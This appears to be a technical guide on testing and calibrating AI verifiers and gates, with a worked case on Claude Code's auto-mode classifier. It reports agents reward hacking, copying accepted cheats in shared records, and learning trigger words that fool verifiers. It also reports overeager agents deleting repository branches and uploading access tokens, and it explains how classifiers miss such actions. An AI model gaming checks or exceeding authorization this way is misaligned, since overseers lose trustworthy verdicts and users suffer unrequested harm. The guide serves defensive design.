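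Labels can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded mathematical steps, are wrong. Clean controls may also contain errors if the only evidence that they are correct is a passed test. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* took model-written programs that had passed one benchmark's private tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

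The labels on supposedly faulty work can also be wrong. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a method for checking translations of mathematics into formal language. On one dataset, the method accepted three statements labeled incorrect, and expert review found that two of them were correct.

People should re-examine the labels that differ from the verifier's verdicts, along with a random sample of those that match. If they re-examined only the labels that differ, every correction would raise the verifier's score.

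### Repeating runs and reporting by type

A single test run can mislead, as it did in the first version of Cross-Context Review. In three runs of the same fresh-session review, the model found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 planted errors. Individual verdicts also change between runs. When Farrag reran 167 reviews that had rejected correct programs, using the same prompt, 28 became acceptances. Three runs of every condition, with the cases in random order, is a sensible minimum.

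Rerunning the same cases adds less information than testing new ones, because verdicts on the same case tend to agree. Running 50 cases four times gives 200 verdicts, but if the correlation between verdicts on the same case is 0.8, the earlier formula for effective votes makes them worth about 59 independent verdicts (200 / [1 + 3 × 0.8]). The designer should average the runs for each case and then calculate the uncertainty across cases.

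The results should give the catch rate and the false rejection rate side by side for each type of error, because an average over all types can hide one that the reviewer always misses. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's grader caught 91% of injected faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that one model caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims in manuscripts, but neither of the two models tested caught any error that reversed a trend.

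### How many cases the test needs

Anthropic's 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates that fit such a count reasonably well. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula for the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For nine misses in 52 dangerous actions, the interval for the true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

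| Misses | Faulty cases | Observed miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 52 | 17.3% | 9.4% to 29.7% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 10 | 200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 25 | 500 | 5% | 3.4% to 7.3% |

Suppose a designer can accept a miss rate of 5% but not 10%. If the verifier misses 5 of 100 faulty cases, its true miss rate could still be 10%. Missing 10 of 200 would rule that out, but a verifier with a true miss rate of 5% could miss 15 of the 200 by chance, and that result would not. The test needs roughly 240 faulty cases to have about an 80% chance of ruling out 10% when the true rate is 5%.

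Comparing two protocols takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates p₁ and p₂, each protocol needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

faulty cases. For 5% and 10%, that is about 430 each. Running both protocols on the same cases reduces the number if they tend to miss the same faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, about 270 shared cases are enough. The same calculation applies to false rejections and clean controls.

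Few teams can collect 270 faults of every type, but far fewer are enough when the verifier catches nearly all or nearly none of them. Catching none of 38 skipped laboratory checks is enough to put the catch rate for that fault below about 10%.

### Checking work that passed

Teams often check only the work the verifier rejected, because there is less of it and users complain about rejections. This shows how many rejections were wrong, but it can't find missed errors, which are all in the work that passed. If the verifier's catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, the team would just see fewer faults in the rejected work.

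In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, a checker that tests individual steps examined 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. It flagged nine (1.5%) in which the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the lab result that justified the decision.

Suppose auditors examine 300 randomly chosen items that passed and find no faults. If a share r of all passed items were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the auditors can be 95% confident that the fault rate among passed items is below 1%. For any sample of n items without faults, this upper bound is roughly 3/n. The bound assumes that the auditors notice every fault. If they notice only 80% of faults, the bound for 300 items rises to 1.25%.

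A verifier can have a low fault rate among passed items without catching any faults. If only 1% of the work is faulty, a verifier that accepts everything will have a 1% fault rate. To estimate the catch rate, the designer has to audit both passed and rejected work. Suppose a verifier handles 10,000 items and rejects 2,700, of which 900 turn out to be faulty. Auditors then find four faulty items in a random sample of 300 from the 7,300 that passed, which suggests that the verifier missed about 97. The estimated catch rate is 900 / (900 + 97), or 90%. With a sample of this size, the interval for the fault rate among passed items is 0.5% to 3.4%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 96%. Auditors should receive passed and rejected items mixed together, without the verdicts, which could influence their judgment.

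### Testing one design choice

A designer can test whether the verifier should see the worker's reasoning by running the verifier twice on the same faulty and clean items, first without the reasoning and then with it. The request, artifact, state, log, model, prompt and verdict form must stay the same, and each review needs a new session. A third run with reasoning from an unrelated task can show whether extra text alone changes the verdict.

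Here is an invented result with 200 faulty and 200 correct items.

| Condition | Catch rate | False rejection rate | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 75% | 15% | 0.60 | 1.71 | +0.18 |
| With reasoning | 65% | 9% | 0.56 | 1.73 | +0.48 |

The reasoning made the verifier more lenient, but there is no sign that it changed how well the verifier tells faulty items from correct ones. If we treat the two conditions as separate samples, c rises by 0.30, with a 95% interval from about +0.09 to +0.50, and d′ rises by 0.02, with an interval from −0.40 to +0.43. A moderate gain or loss in discrimination is therefore still possible. The interval for d′ is twice as wide because d′ is the difference between z(H) and z(F), both of which are uncertain, while c is half their sum. Detecting a small change in d′ therefore takes many more items than finding out whether the verifier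 became stricter.

Resampling gives a more suitable interval because both conditions use the same items. The software draws whole faulty-and-clean pairs at random with replacement, keeping each pair's verdicts from both conditions together, and recalculates the differences. It repeats this several thousand times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the recalculated differences.

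### What to monitor and when to test again

After launch, the designer should track the rejection rate, the share of abstentions and missing verdicts by cause, and how often people overturn a verdict. None of these is enough without regular audits of random samples. The rejection rate is

R = πH + (1 − π)F

where π is the share of work that is faulty. With π = 10%, H = 90% and F = 20%, the gate rejects 27% of the work. If the worker improves and only 5% of its work is faulty, R falls to 23.5%. But R also falls to 23.5% if the worker stays the same and the verifier's catch rate drops to 55%.

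Running a fixed set of faulty and clean cases through review every week or so can show whether the reviewer has changed, since a better worker has no effect on old cases. It can also reveal unannounced changes by a model provider. The set can't detect new kinds of error, so the audits have to continue, and any new errors they find should be added to the next test.

The full test set should be rerun after any change to the verifier's model, prompt, tools or evidence format. If the worker changes, the set also needs new cases, because the new worker's errors may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. In the same study, it rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Harder tasks can therefore raise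 false rejections even when both models stay the same, so a new kind of task is also a reason to retest. Retesting is also needed after any training that uses the verdict as a reward, since the worker may learn to produce the errors that the verifier accepts.

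## Setting the bar and handling rejections

How strict a verifier should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, how common faults are, and what the worker does after a rejection, so measured error rates alone are not enough to decide it.

### When to reject

Let p be the probability that a piece of work is faulty, given everything the verifier has found. Let c_miss be the cost of a missed error and c_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the work does harm only if it is faulty, so the expected cost is p × c_miss. Rejecting it does harm only if it is correct, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FR. Rejection is cheaper when

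p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_FR

which rearranges to

p > c_FR / (c_FR + c_miss)

If missing a fault and rejecting sound work are equally harmful, the verifier should reject work that is more likely faulty than not. If missing a fault is nine times as harmful, it should reject any work with more than a 10% chance of a fault. The threshold can differ from item to item, so a gate might hold a large payment on slight doubt but let a calendar entry through on considerable doubt. The rule only works if the verifier's probability estimates are accurate, meaning that about one in ten of the items rated at 10% are faulty. A designer can check this on the test set.

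Many verifiers return only a verdict, so the designer has to choose between verifiers instead of adjusting a threshold. Suppose verifier A catches 90% of faults and rejects 20% of correct work, while verifier B catches 70% and rejects 5%. Among 1,000 items of which 10% are faulty, A misses 10 faults and falsely rejects 180 items, while B misses 30 and falsely rejects 45. Choosing A avoids 20 missed faults but adds 135 false rejections, so A is better only if a missed fault is more than 135/20 = 6.75 times as harmful as a false rejection.

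| | 10% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A: missed errors, false rejections | 10, 180 | 1, 198 |
| B: missed errors, false rejections | 30, 45 | 3, about 50 |
| A beats B if a missed error costs more than | 6.75 false rejections | 74 false rejections |
| B beats having no review if a missed error costs more than | 0.64 false rejections | 7.1 false rejections |

With π as the share of work that is faulty, the break-even cost ratio between the two verifiers is

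[(1 − π) / π] × (F_A − F_B) / (H_A − H_B)

The second factor is 0.75 at any fault rate, but the first rises from 9 to 99 when the fault rate falls from 10% to 1%. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, A is the right choice at a 10% fault rate and B at 1%. If it is five times as bad, B is right at 10%, and at 1% it is better to have no review.

A designer who can adjust one verifier's strictness can calculate where to put it. Under the signal-detection model, the best criterion is

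c = ln[(1 − π) c_FR / (π c_miss)] / d′

This follows from the rejection rule, because an item on the line must have p equal to the threshold. For A's d′ of 2.12 and a cost ratio of 20, the best c is −0.38 when 10% of the work is faulty and +0.75 when 1% is. The first setting catches 93% of faults and rejects 25% of correct work. The second catches 62% and rejects 3.5%. So a gate well adjusted for one worker can be far too strict for a better one.

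Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, faced this choice when they trained Arbiter, a verifier for programming-contest solutions. They compared versions with and without an extra penalty for accepting faulty programs. On a hard set of 630 programs, two thirds of them faulty, the published rates imply that the penalty reduced missed errors from 46 to 31 and raised false rejections from 49 to 78. That trade is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as a false rejection. If only 10% of the programs were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be more than about 35 times as harmful. Deng and colleagues kept the version without the penalty.

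### What a false rejection costs

Rejecting correct work causes rework at the least, and the worker can also spoil the work by trying to fix it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and gave the same solutions to three reviewers. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite received the critique and revised its answer once.

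| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 52% |
| The worker's own model | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The worker's own model caught the most errors, but gpt-oss-20b produced the only statistically significant gain over no review. The difference between the two reviewers' final accuracies could be due to chance. Also, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which probably lowered both of its rates.

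Self-review did little damage only because the worker ignored most of the bad advice. Of the 18 right answers that the reviewer rejected, the worker kept 15 and changed three to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the accuracy with no review. A false rejection therefore does more harm when the worker is more likely to follow the reviewer's advice.

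False rejections do less harm when the worker can test a complaint before acting on it. *CP-Agent* (2026) describes a programming agent that checks its code against generated tests, some of which are wrong. These tests failed a correct program in 19 cases, but none of the false alarms turned a success into a failure. The agent had a second way to check its program and could look for a genuine counterexample before discarding the program.

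Even a justified rejection can lead to new faults. In *Seq@K* (2026), which studies how models revise their work after feedback, many revisions that addressed every complaint still failed a criterion that the earlier version had met. The verifier therefore has to check the whole revised artifact, not just the fault it named.

People react to false rejections by ignoring the check or getting around it. When 1% of the work is faulty, 88% of B's rejections and 96% of A's are wrong, and a person who has overruled a dozen of them has little reason to read the next one carefully. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reacted when it had to stop and ask permission for many harmless commands. Some switched to a mode that enforces no restrictions. A sizable minority wrote a standing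 rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Others approved commands they did not understand.

These reactions make the simple cost calculation less reliable, because it treats the two error rates as fixed. If false rejections lead people to switch a check off, it no longer catches any faulty work, so beyond some point, making a check stricter may let more faulty work through.

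### How OpenAI balances precision and recall

OpenAI accepts some missed errors in its code reviewer for Codex to avoid this problem. The reviewer reads a proposed code change and leaves comments for the author. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team accepted modestly lower recall (the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds) in return for higher precision (the share of its comments that are right). The team's reason is that developers bypass slow or noisy tools.

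They want the reviewer's findings to maximize

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where C_saved is the harm avoided and C_verification is the cost of having a person check the finding. The value is positive when

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

This is the earlier rejection rule with each loss broken into parts. The loss from a false rejection is the reader's time plus the harm from the false alarm, and the loss from a missed error is the benefit of catching it minus the time the reader would have spent checking. A comment can therefore be correct and still not worth making, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

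Trębacz and colleagues put no figures on these drawbacks and call the balance they chose an "opinionated guess". Developers can shift it with written instructions that tell the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, or as many findings as possible. When the team let the reviewer read the whole codebase and run code, it both caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the change.

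In use, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Neither rate measures precision, because authors can ignore a sound comment or act on a mistaken one, and neither accounts for the bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee, which would be especially unwise with a reviewer designed to withhold uncertain comments.

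The right balance between false alarms and missed bugs depends on the gate. A mistaken comment wastes a few minutes of its reader's time, while a gate that wrongly blocks a release can stop a whole team. A missed bug can do far more harm in a payment system than in a research notebook.

### How an accepted fault spreads

A missed error can also do more harm than the faulty item itself, because other workers may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied this with programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct program failed it. Agents were instructed to report impossible tasks and not to tailor their code to the tests. But the software labelled code "accepted" whenever it passed the visible tests, so agents could get that label only by cheating.

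GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of runs when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. The other OpenAI models tested showed a similar pattern, though it was weaker in some. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

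Copying explains only part of the cheating. When single agents saw no example and were told only that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 still cheated. The 94% figure may be much too high for ordinary work, because honest work had no chance of acceptance in these tasks.

Flagging a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an honest teammate gave a warning, the cheating rate was 82% if the record already marked the cheat as accepted and 20% if the cheat had no label.

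Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record also seems sensible, though Vaid did not test it. Starting a new session for each task may help too. Agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time when they continued in a conversation where a cheat had been accepted, compared with 32% when they started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

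*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating spreads through shared code, but the susceptible models were different. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1%. A designer can't infer how susceptible a worker is from which company developed it.

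Hu and colleagues also derive when a rare cheat will become more common. Suppose each agent sees k accepted submissions before writing its own. Let θ be the chance that it cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u the chance that it succeeds honestly when it sees none. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the accepted work by

R = kθ / u

Cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples, a 20% chance of copying, and a 50% chance of honest success, R is 2.

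Under the same assumptions, a gate that keeps all rejected work out of the shared record multiplies R by (1 − H)/(1 − F). If A's and B's error rates also hold for cheats, A divides R by 8 and B divides it by about 3.2, so either would stop the spread in this example. The false rejection rate matters because rejecting honest work removes examples that would have diluted the cheats.

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, real verifiers blocked most of the cheats, but even those that caught almost all of them rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers accepted more cheats when they could see that the work had passed the default tests, which the cheats were designed to pass.

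Automatically storing accepted work can make fraudulent results spread faster. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of research agents whose platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that searched the library for useful techniques found fraudulent proofs there.

### When the worker can try again

A rejected worker usually gets another attempt, and each attempt is another chance for faulty work to pass review. If each faulty attempt independently has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

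How much harm this does depends on whether the worker can do the task. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that passing a verifier multiplies the odds that work is correct by (1 − F)/(1 − H), provided the verifier's errors are unrelated to the worker's. For A the multiplier is 8. If 90% of attempts are correct, the odds go from 9 to 1 before review to 72 to 1 after it, so 1.4% of accepted work is faulty. Retrying doesn't change that percentage if every attempt has the same 90% chance of being correct. But if the worker can't do a particular task, any work accepted on that task is faulty, and with unlimited attempts something will eventually pass.

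The table shows the results of different rules at A's error rates, assuming that a worker with a faulty solution never fixes it, a worker with a correct solution resubmits it without introducing errors, and the verdicts on different attempts are unrelated.

| Rule | Faulty work that eventually passes | Correct work that never passes |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 20% |
| Two attempts | 19% | 4% |
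| Five attempts | 41% | 0.03% |
| Five attempts, with two passes required each time | 5% | 0.6% |
| The same, if the two verdicts have a correlation of 0.4 | 21% | 0.2% |

Allowing more attempts has the same effect as making the verifier more lenient. The right-hand column is optimistic because a verifier that misreads a requirement will probably reject the same correct work every time.

**Attempt limits** are the simplest remedy. Lowering the limit from five to two cuts the faulty work that gets through by more than half, but it also leaves more correct work unaccepted. That work should go to a person with the reasons for each rejection. A limit also stops a worker from probing the verifier indefinitely. Auto-review, the OpenAI system that approves or denies Codex's riskier actions, ends a run after repeated denials partly for this reason.

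**Specific reasons** help an honest worker repair its work. Auto-review gives Codex a reason with each denial, and Codex finds an acceptable way to continue more than half the time. Deng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B revise contest programs using two kinds of feedback. On the hardest problems, its best program in up to eight submissions scored an average of 39.1 with Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis, and 35.5 with only the contest judge's verdict and score. The comparison did not control for the amount of computing used. There is also little evidence on how much the reasons themselves help in deterministic gates, because Reddy and colleagues did not compare their detailed rejections with a bare refusal.

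Feedback can also push a worker toward cheating. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 almost never copied cheats from examples on its first attempt. With one source of examples, however, it went on to cheat in 14.5% to 24.9% of the tasks where that attempt failed and it received the test errors. A reason for rejection should therefore name the unmet requirement and the evidence, such as the bank total that the report contradicts, without revealing the hidden tests or how the verifier scores the work. *Trust but Verify* (2026) hides the verifier's deliberations from the worker to make it harder for the worker to tailor its answers to them.

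Arbiter gives the worker a diagnosis, but the contest's hidden tests determine whether the program passes. This division of labor seems useful because a worker that learns to satisfy Arbiter still has to pass the tests.

**A fresh verifier** should handle each round, because a verifier with earlier audits and repairs in its context tends to become more lenient. It should be a new session with the same standards, plus the faults named so far as extra requirements to check. Without those extra requirements, the worker could resubmit the same fault until a session overlooks it. Switching to a different model after every rejection carries a similar risk, because a fault can get through if just one of the models tends to miss it. A fresh verifier may correct a false rejection caused by a chance misreading, but not one caused by an ambiguous requirement.

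**Requiring several passes in a row** reduces missed errors the most, but it also increases false rejections. Requiring three independent passes from a verifier with A's rates would let through 0.1% of faulty work on a single attempt, but only 51% of correct work. All the passes must be checks of the same version. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one answer repeatedly, which can make the verdict more reliable, from producing new answers, which only continues the search for one that passes.

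*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a rule for how many passes to require so that the chance of accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. Each check needs an upper limit q on its chance of passing a false claim. A running score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q. The verifier accepts once the score reaches 1/δ and rejects after a single failure. If q is 20%, each pass multiplies the score by 5, so three passes bring it to 125 and keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%.

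The difficulty is establishing q, which must hold for claims that have already passed the earlier checks. Three different kinds of check are more likely to meet that condition than three sessions of one model. The limit also applies to each review separately, so a worker with five attempts could have up to a 5% chance in total.

For most gates, it makes sense to give the worker two or three attempts with specific reasons for each rejection, have a fresh session review each attempt in full, and use a second kind of check to confirm any acceptance that would do serious harm if wrong. None of these studies tested that combination, so the designer should run it from first submission to final outcome and count the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections at the end.

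### When the verdict is a training reward

Resubmission is far more powerful in training, where a worker makes thousands of attempts and changes in response to the verdicts. In a common method, the worker answers the same question several times and gets a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one. Training then compares each reward with the group's average and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

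Falsely accepting a wrong answer trains the worker to repeat it, whereas a false rejection mostly means the worker learns less. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. If the verifier judges all eight correctly, the average score is 0.25, so training pushes the correct answers up by 0.75 and the wrong ones down by 0.25. If it rejects both correct answers, all eight get 0 and the worker learns nothing from the question. If it accepts one wrong answer along with the two correct ones, the average becomes 0.375 and training pushes that wrong answer up by 0.625.

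Correct answers earn an average reward of 1 − F and wrong ones 1 − H. The difference, H − F, is called J. If the errors are random, the worker should in theory learn at a speed proportional to J, learn nothing when J is zero and get worse when J is negative. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) advises developers to estimate J early, because more computing cannot make training work when J is zero or negative.

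Verifiers with the same J can still do different amounts of harm. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers 58 studies of verifier errors in training, report a code-generation experiment that held J at 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when the verifier's errors were mostly false rejections and 14.6 when they were mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. The strict verifier did somewhat less harm than the lenient one, but both lowered the score substantially.

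Much larger losses occur when the worker can learn to trigger a false acceptance. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct working, and its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for normal training.

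The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Few answers contain "python" at first, so testing the verifier before training would have shown a low rate of missed errors. The outcome depends on whether the worker sometimes produces the trigger by chance and gains enough from it to repeat it. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result in which the verifier was a model that stock openings could fool. After training, 94% of the worker's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

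Systematic false rejections teach workers to avoid whatever the verifier tends to reject. When a verifier rejected correct answers in English, the worker switched to Chinese. The switch preserved its arithmetic but would make its answers useless to an English-speaking user. False rejections can also lower the final result. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with an ordinary rule-based checker scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected the checker's false rejections.

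Some false acceptances do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with a standard set of weak programming tests. The tests gave undeserved rewards to 8.8% of attempts, and close to half of those programs were actually wrong. However, the share did not grow during training, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on separate problems was unaffected. The worker apparently found no simple trick it could repeat.

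Occasional access to a trusted verifier can limit the damage. In the arithmetic experiments, using one every tenth step meant that progress was delayed rather than stuck at a plateau. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. For a strict rule-based checker, a less demanding remedy is to have a small model recheck only the answers it rejects. In one study, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%, but the study did not report how often the small model wrongly accepted an answer.

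At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues allow training checks to be over-sensitive because catching mistakes matters more there, while the reviewer that developers see has to avoid false alarms. They keep the two separate because a worker that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check may become too cautious or adopt a style that frustrates users. Separation also means that the final check is not the one the worker learned to satisfy in training.

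## A worked case: approving actions in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for the developer's approval before each edit or command. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in the developer's place. The agent is the worker and the classifier is the verifier.

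Anthropic reports that developers were accepting 93% of the permission prompts and that some had turned them off. The company's incident log includes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls these actions overeager, because the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. The classifier therefore has to judge whether the user authorized an action as well as whether it is dangerous.

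### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as a shell command with its arguments. Claude Code withholds the agent's own text and everything the tools return.

Anthropic withholds the agent's text from the classifier because it could lead to a bad decision, for example if it says the agent owns the branch it is trying to delete. Explanations do tend to make verifiers lenient. Anthropic also withholds tool results because they can contain text written by strangers, which can't influence a classifier that never reads it.

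Anthropic also tested adding the agent's messages and the tool results. This lowered performance on a set of real overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and gave the agent's framing more influence. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so it's unclear which addition lowered performance. A classifier that read only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

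The chosen design sometimes leaves the classifier without the information it needs to judge an action. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the running jobs and tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier sees the job ID in the command but not the list it came from, so it can't tell whether the agent found the ID or made it up, or whether the job belongs to someone else. Anthropic accepts this drawback because the design protects against hostile text.

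Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier some facts that the surrounding software collects itself. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes in the repository before a command that would discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also reads the project's standing instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the classifier is given information on whether an upload's destination is public or private. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly with this kind of context. Anthropic had seen some of the test cases, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic had not seen.

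### Which actions skip it

Many actions never reach the classifier. In the March design, Anthropic let three kinds through without a check:

- actions that only read, such as opening or searching files;
- actions that match a rule the user has written to allow them, unless the rule is broad enough to permit any code at all;
- edits to files inside the project directory, because developers can review them through version control.

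The current rules have exceptions. Edits to certain sensitive files in the project, such as the repository's own settings, now go to the classifier. Some actions skip the classifier because a stricter rule applies. For example, Claude Code blocks any command that the user has written a rule to forbid.

### Two stages of judgment

The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question.

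The classifier applies these instructions in two stages. First, a fast filter, prompted to "err on the side of blocking", answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so few reach the slower second stage. Anthropic measured the filter alone and the two stages together.

| | False rejections in 10,000 real calls | Misses in 52 real overeager actions | Misses in 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
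|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 500 harmless calls checked, the filter alone would block about 42 and the two stages together about 2. The second stage can release an action the filter flagged but can't catch one it passed, so adding the second stage can only raise the miss rate. The rates imply that the second stage releases about 95% of the harmless calls the filter flags and about 11% of the overeager ones.

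The second stage makes the classifier much more lenient (c rises from −0.07 to +0.85), but it also seems to improve discrimination (d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6). These estimates, calculated from the rates above, are rough because the two kinds of error come from different sets of actions, and because with only 52 overeager actions the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the previous section's rule for weighing misses against false rejections. If one checked call in 1,000 were overeager, the filter alone would be better only if a miss did nearly 800 times as much harm as a false rejection. A false rejection usually leads to one retry, so losing a production database could easily do more than 800 times as much harm, but losing a scratch file would not.

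In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every fix did more harm than good. The current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. The user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, and the approval normally covers one action.

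### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person gets the ordinary permission prompts again.

The low false rejection rate makes these limits workable. If the filter acted alone, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked calls (20 / 0.085). With both stages, it would take about 5,000 calls. But false rejections can cluster. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

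In March, Claude Code ended a run if it reached a limit when nobody was there to ask. According to the current documentation, an unattended run now continues, but the blocked action still doesn't go ahead. This keeps a few false rejections from ending a long job, but it also seems to remove the cap on attempts in unattended sessions.

Claude Code mostly fails closed when the classifier gives no verdict. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Error reference* describes three cases. If the classifier is overloaded, the action does not run and the agent usually tries again. If the classifier's reply is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action. If the conversation is too long for the classifier to read, a person decides, or an unattended run ends because retrying can't help. Reading files and editing the project still work in all three cases, since those actions don't need the classifier.

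It is hard to tell how well the gate works from the number of blocks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false rejection rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of at least one false rejection, so many of those blocks could have been mistakes.

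### The comparison with human approvers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans and published a comparison of auto mode with human approvers. The result favors Anthropic's own product. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

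Anthropic reports that the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that repeated prompts made them less attentive. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

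According to the published counts, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised auto mode's catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

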